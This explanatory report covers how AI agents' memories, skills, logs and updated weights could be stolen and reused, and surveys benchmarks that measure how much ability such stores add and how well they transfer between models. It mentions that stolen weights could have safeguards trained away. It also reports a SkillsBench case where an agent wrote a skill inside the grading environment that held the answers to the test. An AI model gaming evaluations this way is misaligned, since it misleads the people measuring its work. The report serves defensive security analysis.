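# Protecting AI agents' memory, skill libraries and experience stores from theft and reuse

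## Where an agent's ability is kept

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Its ability depends first on its weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. It also depends on what the agent has picked up in use: notes on earlier work, packaged instructions, logs of past attempts, and sometimes changes to the weights themselves. A store is anything outside the originally released weights that keeps what an agent has learned. A thief who copies a store may gain part of the agent's ability without touching the model. The main worry is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, to people or states that lacked it.

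### Frozen weights and changing text

A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on its weights and the text in its context window. This text includes the user's request, standing instructions, any files the agent has opened and the session so far. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this text, runs the tools and loads memories and skills.

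A model with weights θ and working text x gives each possible output y a probability P(y | x, θ). Training changes θ. An agent's behaviour can still improve when its weights are frozen, because the harness can add a useful note m to the model's input, so that the output comes from P(y | m, x, θ).

Continual learning means lasting improvement from use after release, through stored text or changed weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses persistence to distinguish it from other kinds of improvement. A model that searches longer, or samples several answers and picks one, may do better on a single query, but the system is the same afterwards and nothing carries over to later work.

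Developers have practical reasons to prefer stored text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that repeated training after release takes a lot of computation, can damage abilities the model already had (catastrophic forgetting) and offers no reliable way to undo an error. Lengthening the working text has problems too, since models use some parts of a long text better than others and the text is lost when the session ends. Hou and colleagues describe a gradient from the weights, through external memory, to the working text. Along it, the contents become easier to write and easier for people to read, but recall becomes less dependable and capacity shrinks.

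### Retrieved memory

Memory consists of notes or past cases that an agent saves and later retrieves into its working text. Products differ a good deal in when they save it.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. A more capable version began rolling out on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. It also revises old entries, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of its memories.

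Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries information between sessions in two ways, according to Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026. People write instruction files, named CLAUDE.md, with details such as build commands and coding conventions. As it works, Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on the corrections and preferences that come up. Both load at the start of every conversation, because each session otherwise begins blank. Hou and colleagues would class the instruction files as protocols rather than memory, along with system prompts and other rules. The distinction would matter little to a thief, since both the files and the notes are text loaded into the same conversation.

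Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, also update their memory through Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting. In a personal blog post, Reece (2026) finds this approach fairly transparent.

Research systems use a wider range of forms, including relational tables, knowledge graphs and vector indices. A vector index turns each entry into a list of numbers so that a search can find entries close in meaning to the current task. The search is the weak point because a stored entry can rank so low that the agent never sees it again, and an irrelevant entry that ranks high can do harm.

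A system can also store memory as the model's activations instead of text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while reading, and the system can feed them back in later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that saved activations are tied to one particular model and are difficult to inspect, edit or move to another.

### Skills

A skill is a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and reference files. Memory in the ordinary sense records what happened or what is true, while a skill records how to do something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of skills for agents, define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R):

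- C is a test of whether the skill suits the present situation and goal.
- π is the procedure itself, in words, code, a trained controller or a mixture.
- T determines when the procedure has finished, successfully or not.
- R is the interface: the name, inputs and outputs through which an agent or another program calls the skill.

The agent needs C to tell when the skill applies, and whatever called the skill needs T to determine when to resume. The definition also distinguishes skills from tools and plans. A tool, such as a web search, is a single operation with no decisions inside it. A plan normally lasts for only one session.

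Several products now use a looser format than this. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any form. Optional subfolders contain scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates and data tables. The description roughly corresponds to C. There is no field for T, so any rule about when to stop has to go into the instructions.

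In an example from Anthropic, Claude already knew a lot about PDF files but had limited means of changing them, and a skill enabled it to fill in forms. At startup, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill into the agent's working text, at about 100 tokens per skill. When a request matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the scripts and reference files only when the task calls for them. An agent with fifty skills therefore starts with around 5,000 tokens of descriptions, roughly the recommended maximum for one skill's full instructions, and its library can grow well beyond what the working text could hold at once.

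Both people and agents can write skills. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a person or agent notices a recurring task, refines a way of doing it through repeated attempts, and turns the successful attempts into a stable procedure. Voyager, a research agent that plays the video game Minecraft, develops skills this way, writing them as code. It attempts progressively harder tasks, and when it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate for its skill library.

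The folder format has spread beyond Anthropic, where it originated. IBM's documentation for watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building agents, describes the same SKILL.md file and staged loading. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)*, a weaker source, lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw among the adopters. Because these products share a format, a skill folder taken from one should at least load in another, though the second model may not benefit from it.

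### Experience records

An experience record is a log of an agent's observations, actions and results on a task. The harness can write it automatically as the agent works, including the failed commands, error messages and abandoned approaches that a tidy note would leave out.

Many systems distil raw logs into notes or skills because feeding the logs back into a model's working text tends to bury the useful parts and slow the agent down. Hou and colleagues warn that a summary may omit the reason behind a hard-won improvement, and a later step can then silently undo the improvement. The full log, if it survives, may still contain that reason, so it can be worth stealing even when a thief already has the notes made from it.

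Logs can also become training data. Developers keep a collection of experience records, called a replay buffer, for this purpose. The technique comes from older work on catastrophic forgetting, which mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into training on new material. Hou and colleagues report a result in which researchers used a small buffer of the original training text while teaching new material to models of 405 million and 10 billion weights, and performance on the old material barely suffered. That buffer held ordinary text, but an agent's logs can serve as well. AgentEvolver, a research system, uses its logs to adjust the weights through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and also stores selected logs in a memory for later consultation.

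### Weights that change after release

Experience can also be stored in the model's weights. Developers may adjust all of them or train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a particular base model's behaviour. Only weight changes learned from use after release count as a store. The model doesn't need to search for a lesson stored this way. The lesson takes effect whenever the model runs, and it may carry over to cases quite unlike the one it came from. But once training has spread a lesson across many weights, it is much harder to find, trace to its origin or delete than an entry in a file.

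Among widely used products, the clearest documented case is Composer, the coding model of the company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. It converts the users' responses into reward signals.
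3. It adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it.

Live comparisons using Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The share of the agent's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science teaching site, dates Cursor's account to March 2026, and the company may have changed the procedure since.

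Even here, the weights stay fixed while a version is in service, and the learning happens in a batch between versions. The cycle pools lessons from many customers in one shared model, so it creates no separate store for each customer, though Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic describe memory in ChatGPT and Claude Code as context that the product gives the model, with no change to its weights.

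Updating a model's weights while it is in use is still mainly a research technique. In one method, TTRL, a model answers an unlabelled question several times, treats the majority answer as correct and trains on it.

### One lesson, from failure to training data

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. The tests fail because they need Redis, a database program that is not running on that computer. The programmer explains this and asks the agent to remember it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* uses this requirement as an example of something to save, and describes how the agent's memory worked as of June 2026.

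Claude writes the note to a folder on the programmer's own machine, which contains an index called MEMORY.md and separate files by topic. Suppose Claude puts the detail in debugging.md and adds a short pointer to the index. A week later the programmer opens a new session, and the working text contains nothing from the old conversation. The harness loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. When the programmer asks for the tests again, the agent follows the pointer, reads the topic file, starts Redis and gets a clean run, with no change to θ.

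The same lesson could also be stored in a skill or in the model's weights. If the tests need several preparatory steps, someone might expand the note into a skill, with a script that starts the database before running them. The logs of the two sessions, if anyone keeps them, show the same request failing without Redis and succeeding with it. A developer could use those logs to train the model, rewarding the second course of action and penalising the first. After enough examples of this kind, the model might check for missing services without a note to prompt it. Hou and colleagues describe a system, SKILL0, that already does a version of this last step. It first accumulates a library of skills and then trains selected ones into the model's weights.

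If an agent has saved a lesson, such as how to start a database, as a note, a script, a log and a change in weights, deleting one of them leaves the others in place. That lesson is harmless, but an agent that probes networks for weaknesses could save a method for getting past a particular defence in the same way.

### Why security has centred on weights

Security policy for AI models has concentrated on the weights, and RAND, a research organisation, built its scale of security levels around them. There is good reason for this, because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing and expert work, while the result can be copied like any other large file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single commercial drive. A thief with the hardware to run the copy can use it immediately, and can try to train away its safeguards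 without the developer being able to intervene. The weights are also identifiable files, so a company can list them, encrypt them, restrict which machines hold them and monitor who opens them.

Stores only partly fit this description. Some take a lot of work to build, because each entry came from hours of failed attempts or an expert's correction, but many notes would be easy to rediscover. Stores are even easier to copy than weights. The part of Claude Code's memory index that loads at startup is at most 25 kilobytes, about one eighty-millionth of those two terabytes. Whether a thief could use a store immediately is less certain than with weights, because it depends on whether a different model can benefit from what the original model wrote.

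Stores are also kept in different places. Claude Code's notes are on individual programmers' machines, teams share their instruction files through version control, and skill folders can pass from one agent to another. Weights updated after release are the easiest to protect with existing measures, although for a model like Composer those measures have to cover a new version several times a day.

A developer could therefore keep its original weights perfectly secure and still have some of its agents' abilities stolen. How much of a dangerous ability would someone get by copying the stores but not the model?

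## Measuring how much ability a store adds

To find out how much a store contributes, run the same tasks twice with the same model and harness, and make the store available in only one of the runs. Two figures summarise the difference, both based on the percentage of tasks the agent solves:

- Uplift = with − without
- Normalised gain = (with − without) / (100 − without)

Uplift is in percentage points. Normalised gain divides uplift by the largest possible improvement, because an agent that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most 10 points. Both are negative if the store makes the agent perform worse.

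The largest published test of this kind, in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a collection of tasks paired with skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run in the Codex harness, solved 46.8% of the tasks without skills and 66.5% with them, an uplift of 19.7 points. Dividing that uplift by the 53.2 points between the score without skills and a perfect score gives a normalised gain of 37.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, run in Google's own harness, went from 36.0% to 60.8%. Its uplift was larger, at 24.8 points, but its normalised gain was nearly the same, at 38.7%, because it started lower.

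### SkillsBench

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, natural science, cybersecurity and office work. Li and colleagues estimate that a specialist would need at least an hour for all but six of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of them. Each task comes with an isolated computing environment, a script that marks the result pass or fail, and skills that contributors drew from public repositories or their own experience. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to choose them by name and description. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

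Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, a normalised gain of 25.5%. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the open-source harness OpenHands. Each score has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. One task required agents to identify places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. They passed only 1.9% of the time on their own, but 68.5% of the time with a skill that named the standard statistical method and the exact function calls. On an intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Skills made performance worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. For proliferation, the jumps from near zero matter more than the average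 because in those cases the store supplied something the agent lacked. Anyone measuring a sensitive store should therefore look at uplift task by task.

Skills can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them (32.7%).

These results probably overstate what an ordinary skill adds, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Length was a poor guide to value. The shortest skills added 19.0 points and the most exhaustive only 0.7, although just five tasks had skills that long.

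### Skills that agents write themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In one session, an agent examined the task and was told to write skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three combinations of model and harness scored lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

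Bad advice was not the only cause of the loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the new skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, and on one task writing the skills took up so much of it that the agent never produced an answer. Skills that agents did use could mislead them badly. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object gave the wrong unit of length, and both attempts were off by a factor of about a thousand, though Li and colleagues later changed the marking script to accept that reading of the units too. The size of the loss evidently depends on the set-up, since Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier SkillsBench figure of only 1.3 points.

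In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from skills that an agent had tested and revised. They ran 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, always with GPT-6 Luna in Codex. The last two columns below are calculated from their pass rates.

| Skills available | Pass rate (%) | Uplift (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | – | – |
| Self-generated | 42.9 | −2.6 | −4.8 |
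| SkillCreator (an automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing tool) | 48.0 | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| SkillEvolver (an earlier optimiser) | 54.5 | +9.0 | +16.5 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 | +10.9 | +20.0 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 | +15.2 | +27.9 |

Since the model and harness were the same in every row, the difference between 42.9% and 60.7% must come from how the skills were made. A self-generated skill contains what the agent expects to work before it has tried the task. Skill∞ starts from a generic skill and improves it in a loop:

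1. An optimising agent has another agent attempt a practice version of the task with the current skill.
2. It reads the logs to find out what went wrong. It can also read the practice task's tests and reference solution.
3. It writes one or two revised skills, and states in advance what result would show that a revision had failed.
4. It scores the revisions and sends them to a separate reviewer that has not seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects any skill that agents never load.
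5. It chooses which version to continue from, and stops after at most four revisions.

In a task that involved exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the agent failed all five test attempts with the generic skill. The optimiser found that the individual parts were correct but some were in the wrong place in the combined files. It added a script that positioned the parts correctly, and the agent then passed all five attempts. Voyager, the early skill library, also relied on practice.

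The optimiser's own instructions are also a skill, and Tao and colleagues had the optimiser use the same method to improve them. Without that step, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with human-curated skills.

The comparison with human-curated skills is somewhat unfair, because the optimiser could practise first. Its practice tasks came from *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which changed the data and file names but kept the structure of each task and the form of the expected output, whereas SkillsBench's contributors were supposed to write skills for a whole class of problems. The Skill∞ result therefore shows that an agent can build a very good store for work it can practise and have marked, but not that it can beat human experts in general.

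Human-curated skills also remained ahead in some domains. In cybersecurity, they raised the pass rate to 68.6%, while Skill∞ stayed at 51.4%, the same as with no skills. But there were only seven cybersecurity tasks, so each counts for about 14 percentage points, and Skill∞ came out slightly ahead when Tao and colleagues switched to another harness, OpenCode. In finance, Skill∞ did slightly worse than no skills.

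A store can add a lot of ability and still not be worth stealing. Zhang and colleagues' optimiser raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 29.9% to 56.9%, at a cost of $3.92 per task. Someone with similar practice tasks and a way to mark them could make an equivalent skill for about the same cost. A skill is harder to replace when practice is slow, dangerous or difficult to mark.

### Memory built from experience

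The same comparison works for memory. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests a memory that starts empty and grows as the agent works through a series of tasks. After each attempt, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and writes short lessons from both successes and failures. On later tasks, the harness retrieves the lessons from the most similar past attempts.

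On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, this memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 40.5% to 48.8%, an uplift of 8.3 points and a normalised gain of 13.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.2 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.6 points. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, the gains were smaller, at 4.6 points for Flash and 3.4 for Pro. Today's leading models are well ahead of these and might gain more or less.

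Ouyang and colleagues used stronger baselines than an agent with no memory. On WebArena, an agent using Flash reached 42.1% with a memory of past logs and 44.1% with a memory of successful routines. They also checked whether extra computation could explain the gain. On the shopping tasks, a single attempt with memory succeeded more often (49.7%) than the best of five attempts without it (42.2%).

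Lessons from failures accounted for nearly a third of the improvement. On the same shopping tasks, the agent scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Some of these failures may have been mislabelled, since the judge that classified the attempts was right 72.7% of the time. A company that protects its agents' successful methods but not its logs of failed attempts could be leaving a good part of the value unprotected.

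The overall scores probably understate what a mature memory adds, because they include early tasks attempted when the memory was nearly empty. A better test for an existing store would be to freeze it and run new tasks with and without it.

### Stored answers

A store can score well because it contains the answers to the test. This happened in SkillsBench's most striking success for a self-generated skill, on a task to fix a web page whose layout shifted as it loaded. Claude Code passed every time with the skill it had written and never with the curated one. It had written its skill inside the environment used for marking. The skill named the faulty components and every page element that the marking script would check, so it would be of little use on any other web page.

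Li and colleagues tried to keep answers out of the curated skills by rejecting any skill that contained a task's file names, expected outputs or exact solution commands. Zhang and colleagues took more precautions. They built skills on one version of a task and tested them on another, blocked the agent's access to the test folder, and had a fresh agent search each skill for details copied from the practice data.

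A stored answer to a single problem can still be useful to a thief, for example if it records how to get into a particular company's network. Testing on fresh tasks shows whether a store improves an agent's general ability, but checking whether it also contains specific secrets requires reading it or testing it on the original targets.

### The harness and the baseline

Changing the harness between the run without a store and the run with it can make the store look better than it is. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.1% without skills in OpenHands and 61.2% with skills in Claude Code. The difference is 19.1 points, but within OpenHands the skills added only 11.1. Anyone who upgrades an agent's software and adds a memory at the same time will have this problem.

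Even a properly matched test applies only to the combination of model and harness tested. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same skills with three models in three harnesses. On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Judging from the logs, a recommended procedure could hinder an agent that struggled to carry it out or adapt it.

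The harness also affects whether the agent finds the store. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded all the relevant skills in 49% of runs when only those skills were present, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were added. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent that loads the right skill may still fail because it runs out of time or lacks a piece of software. Low uplift can therefore mean that the store is poor or that the agent barely used it. Evaluators should be able to tell which from the logs, and a thief could fix the second problem by picking out the useful files by hand.

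A weak baseline also inflates uplift, though less obviously. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate run of the benchmark updated on 19 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points from skills in OpenHands, compared with 13.6 in Li and colleagues' results. Its scores with skills were close, at 49.1% and 47.2%, so most of the difference comes from its score without skills, which works out at about 27.9% for Vals AI and was 33.5% for Li and colleagues. MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.3 show the same pattern to a lesser degree. It isn't clear why the baselines differ, but a gap of several points between two careful runs is a reason not to rely on a single run.

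The measured uplift also depends on what the comparison agent has in place of the store, and it will tend to look larger if that agent has nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their uplift could come from having more text to work with, and they did not test the agents with irrelevant text of the same length. For decisions about protection, the most useful baseline is what a thief could achieve without the store, through means such as public skills, repeated attempts and ordinary web search.

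### Memories that mislead

Some stored lessons are true only where the agent learned them. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that practised on a medical intake form and learned to leave a field blank if the instructions didn't mention it. The agent was then tested on a small-claims court form, where some boxes must be ticked "no" when the topic doesn't come up. It succeeded in all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it, even though most of what it had learned about filling in PDF files was correct. A second round of practice on the same medical form only reinforced the mistake.

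Memory can also lower an agent's performance. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a memory of successful routines (40.8%) than with no memory (41.7%). When Ouyang and colleagues added failed attempts to that memory on the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, because the system had no way to turn a failure into a warning.

A store with zero uplift overall may still contain excellent entries, because bad entries can cancel out their benefit. A thief who deletes the bad entries could get more from the store than its owner does. Testing groups of entries separately would reveal this, but it takes many more runs.

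### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from harmless tasks, and uplift varies too much between domains to use these results to predict uplift on harmful ones. In SkillsBench, uplift ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. Cybersecurity tasks gained 18.9 points, but they include defensive work such as detecting an intrusion, so this figure may be a poor guide to uplift on attacks.

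The little evidence on offensive security points the other way. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), Chacko and colleagues gave agents skills for more than 120 hacking-contest challenges and found no statistically significant gain. The survey attributes this to the command line reporting errors immediately, which lets the agent correct itself without a guide. That is plausible, but the conditions differed by as much as 8.9 points and the test could not distinguish even that from chance, so skills may still provide a moderate benefit.

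Tests on harmless tasks could also understate the danger. Li and colleagues found that skills helped most with specialised procedures that were rare in the models' training data. If developers deliberately keep dangerous procedures out of training data, a store containing them might add more ability than these averages indicate. To find out, a developer would have to run the comparison on dangerous tasks in a controlled setting.

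## Testing whether memories and skills work in another model

A store may not help a thief as much as it helps its owner, because the thief will probably run a different model. Transfer therefore needs a separate test, in which a model other than the one that built the store uses it.

### The frozen-store test

The test compares a second model with and without the first model's store:

1. Model A works through some tasks and builds the store.
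2. The evaluator freezes the store, so that its contents stay the same from then on.
3. Model B attempts a set of tasks with read-only access to the store.
4. Model B attempts the same tasks in the same harness with no store.

The difference between B's two scores measures how much the borrowed store improved its performance. If B could write to the store, it would add its own lessons, and the evaluator could no longer tell how much the borrowed ones had contributed.

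The test has to include B's score without the store. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, using skills optimised for GPT-5.5, kept 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score on average. Part of that score must come from what GPT-5.4-mini can do without any skills, so the 81.3% alone doesn't show how well the skills transferred.

A second figure shows how close B gets to the agent that owned the store:

- Gap closed = (B with A's store − B alone) / (A with A's store − B alone)

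A score of 0% means the store made no difference to B, and 100% means B performed as well as A. This may be the more useful figure for assessing proliferation, because it compares the thief's agent (B) with the agent whose ability the owner is worried about spreading (A).

### Two banking agents swap memories

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran the frozen-store test in both directions between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral Large is a reasonable stand-in for a thief's model because anyone can download its weights. All three work for The Memory Company, which sells memory systems and made the one in the experiment, though they have released their data and software.

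The tasks came from the banking part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks to a customer played by another model, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread across about 700 policy documents, which the agent can search with or without a memory. Leading models had scored around 25%, and the best reached only about 40% even with the crucial documents already in its context.

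Each model first built a store of its own, starting from nothing. It attempted every task once, then every task a second time, and so on for four rounds. After each conversation the agent wrote down a rule of the form "when the customer does this, then take this action". Tablan and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback:

- **Experience:** the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure it could record what to avoid, but not what it should have done.
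- **Instruction:** after a failure the agent also received the correct sequence of actions, and wrote its rule from that.

They then froze the two stores built from instruction and gave each one to the other model, which could search the store but not change it. The researchers checked the number of entries and the time of the last write before and after. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

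| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Own store, experience | 10.3 | not run |
| Own store, instruction | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| The other model's finished store | 28.9 | 31.4 |

Corrections helped Mistral much more than verdicts did. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with instruction and 5 with experience. The transferred stores therefore contained outside knowledge as well as what the models had worked out themselves, much as a company's store might contain its experts' corrections.

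Using the other model's store improved Mistral's score by 22.4 points (95% interval 16.0 to 28.9) and Sonnet's by 6.6 (1.8 to 11.9). Mistral gained more mainly because Sonnet, while building its store, had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, whereas Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved alone. On those tasks, the success rates with the borrowed store were similar, at about 31% of attempts in one direction and 32% in the other, although seven tasks are too few to give a reliable rate.

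The borrower succeeded in only 31% of its attempts at tasks that the store's builder had solved. To benefit from the memory, it had to decide to search it, find the right rule, recognise that the rule applied and carry it out. The scores don't show which of these steps went wrong.

Sonnet failed two of the tasks in all eight attempts, four without memory and four while building its store, but Mistral solved each of them three times out of four using Sonnet's store. Sonnet had received the correct actions after every failure in the instruction rounds, so it probably saved rules that it never managed to apply. An owner who tested the store only with Sonnet would have judged those entries worthless.

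Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and their intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs. The feedback was also always correct, which it wouldn't be in a real memory bank.

### How much of the gap the store closed

From the figures in the table, Sonnet's store closed about two-thirds of the gap between Mistral alone and Sonnet with its own store:

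(28.9 − 6.4) / (39.7 − 6.4) = 22.5 / 33.3 ≈ 68%

This comparison is rough because Sonnet's 39.7% is an average over four rounds, the first of which began with an empty store, while Mistral had the finished store from its first attempt. In the fourth round, Sonnet solved 48 of the 97 tasks, or 49.5%. Using that score instead gives 22.5 / 43.1, or about 52%.

The same problem affects the comparison between Mistral's two scores with memory. Mistral scored higher with Sonnet's store (28.9%) than with its own (17.0%), but it solved 23 tasks (23.7%) in its last round with its own store. A cleaner experiment would also have each model read its own finished store.

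A larger objection is that the models were tested on the same 97 tasks that had produced the stores. Rules written from corrections had to include the exact names of tools and bank products from the correct solution, so the stores came close to containing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help. They also argue that if the stores held only answers, they would not have transferred to another model. This second argument is weak, since another model can read a written answer as easily as a general rule.

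The experiment is good evidence that solutions to recurring problems can move between models, but it says little about new kinds of problem.

### Borrowed memory on unfamiliar tasks

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of stored answers by removing all memories that came from the benchmark being tested. The agents wrote programs, fixed software and reproduced scientific results, and could draw only on lessons from other kinds of coding work. The table gives average success on a single attempt across three benchmarks.

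| Model using the memory | No memory (%) | Borrowed memory (%) | Own memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 from DeepSeek V3.2; 52.8 from Qwen3-Coder | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 from GPT-5-mini | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 from GPT-5-mini | 41.3 |

Borrowed memory raised every average score, but by no more than 1.5 points, and it never beat the model's own memory. On individual benchmarks, it lowered the score in 4 of 12 comparisons. With at most 100 tasks per benchmark, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Transfer to unfamiliar work looks possible but slight here, with much smaller gains than in the banking experiment.

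In other experiments, borrowed memory made models perform substantially worse on some tests. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a memory built by the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 52.2% to 50.6% on a set of mathematics problems and from 42.7% to 34.1% on a programming test, though it gained about a point on each of two other tests. Llama 3 8B, from a different family of models, fell from 27.4% to 18.8% on the same mathematics problems and from 73.0% to 56.6% on an easier set.

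Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger model's memories, which record its preferred methods and shortcuts along with how to solve a problem. Those methods may not suit a model that reasons differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also did worse on the easier set with its own memory (63.2%) than with none. These models are old and very small by current standards, and some of the decline may come from giving them more text than they could handle.

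Their remedy was to have different models attempt the same problem, compare a good attempt with a worse one, and turn the difference into advice on what to do and what to avoid. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four tests to 71.6%, from 57.1% with no memory and 55.0% with the larger model's memory. But each model retrieved only lessons from comparisons it had taken part in, so a thief using a different model would have to run new comparisons to get the same benefit.

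A small model can also do better with borrowed memory than with its own. In Bo, Zhang and colleagues' *ViLoMem* (2025), an 8-billion-weight Qwen model correctly answered 65.5% of a set of university-level questions with images, 69.9% with a memory of its own mistakes and 71.3% with memories of larger models' mistakes. However, larger Qwen models wrote the lessons in every case, so the small model's own memory covered its mistakes but did not contain lessons it had written. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), a 27-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a spatial reasoning test rose from 54.1% to 63.5% with a memory built by a 122-billion-weight Qwen model. As in the banking experiment, the larger model had built the memory on the same test.

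Whether memories remain useful may depend more on the kind of task than on the model. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memories remained more useful when the model changed than when the dataset changed. A different model often still did better with the memories than with none, though in several cases they helped it less than they had helped the model that built them.

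### Choosing which borrowed memories to use

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of sharing memories among agents, using GAIA, a set of 301 questions that require research and tool use. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with no memory. Five of the six methods lowered its score, the worst to 41.9%, while the paper's own system raised it to 52.2%.

XferAgent picks memories partly by how well earlier tasks went when agents had those memories in their context. Removing this information from the ranking lowered accuracy to 48.2%, the same as with no memory. If that result is reliable, records of which entries have worked are a valuable part of the store, and a thief who copied the notes without these records would get less value from them.

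The improvement from 48.2% to 52.2% may not be reliable, since it amounts to 12 more correct answers. In a separate check on 45 questions, accuracy varied by as much as 11 points between settings that selected the same memories.

XferAgent also mainly tests sharing between agents that run the same model. Its GAIA agents had worked on different questions and, in one experiment, used different harnesses. The exception was a test on simulated household chores, in which a newer 27-billion-weight model rewrote and then used memories from runs by a 9-billion-weight Qwen model. The newer model's success rate rose from 84.7% to 88.7%. Two of the rival methods reached 88.3%.

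### When a weaker agent has the real skills

Skills might be more portable than memories because they set out a procedure step by step. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same skills to two agents. The stronger agent was Codex running GPT-5.5, and the weaker one was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, running in the OpenHands harness.

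Codex succeeded in 80.44% of attempts with its skills. The weaker agent succeeded in 21.13% with no skills and 30.64% with the real ones, which closed only 16% of its gap with Codex. Lyu and colleagues call the remaining difference of about 50 points the skill execution gap. In this case, a thief with a perfect copy of the store would have gained a fairly small part of Codex's ability.

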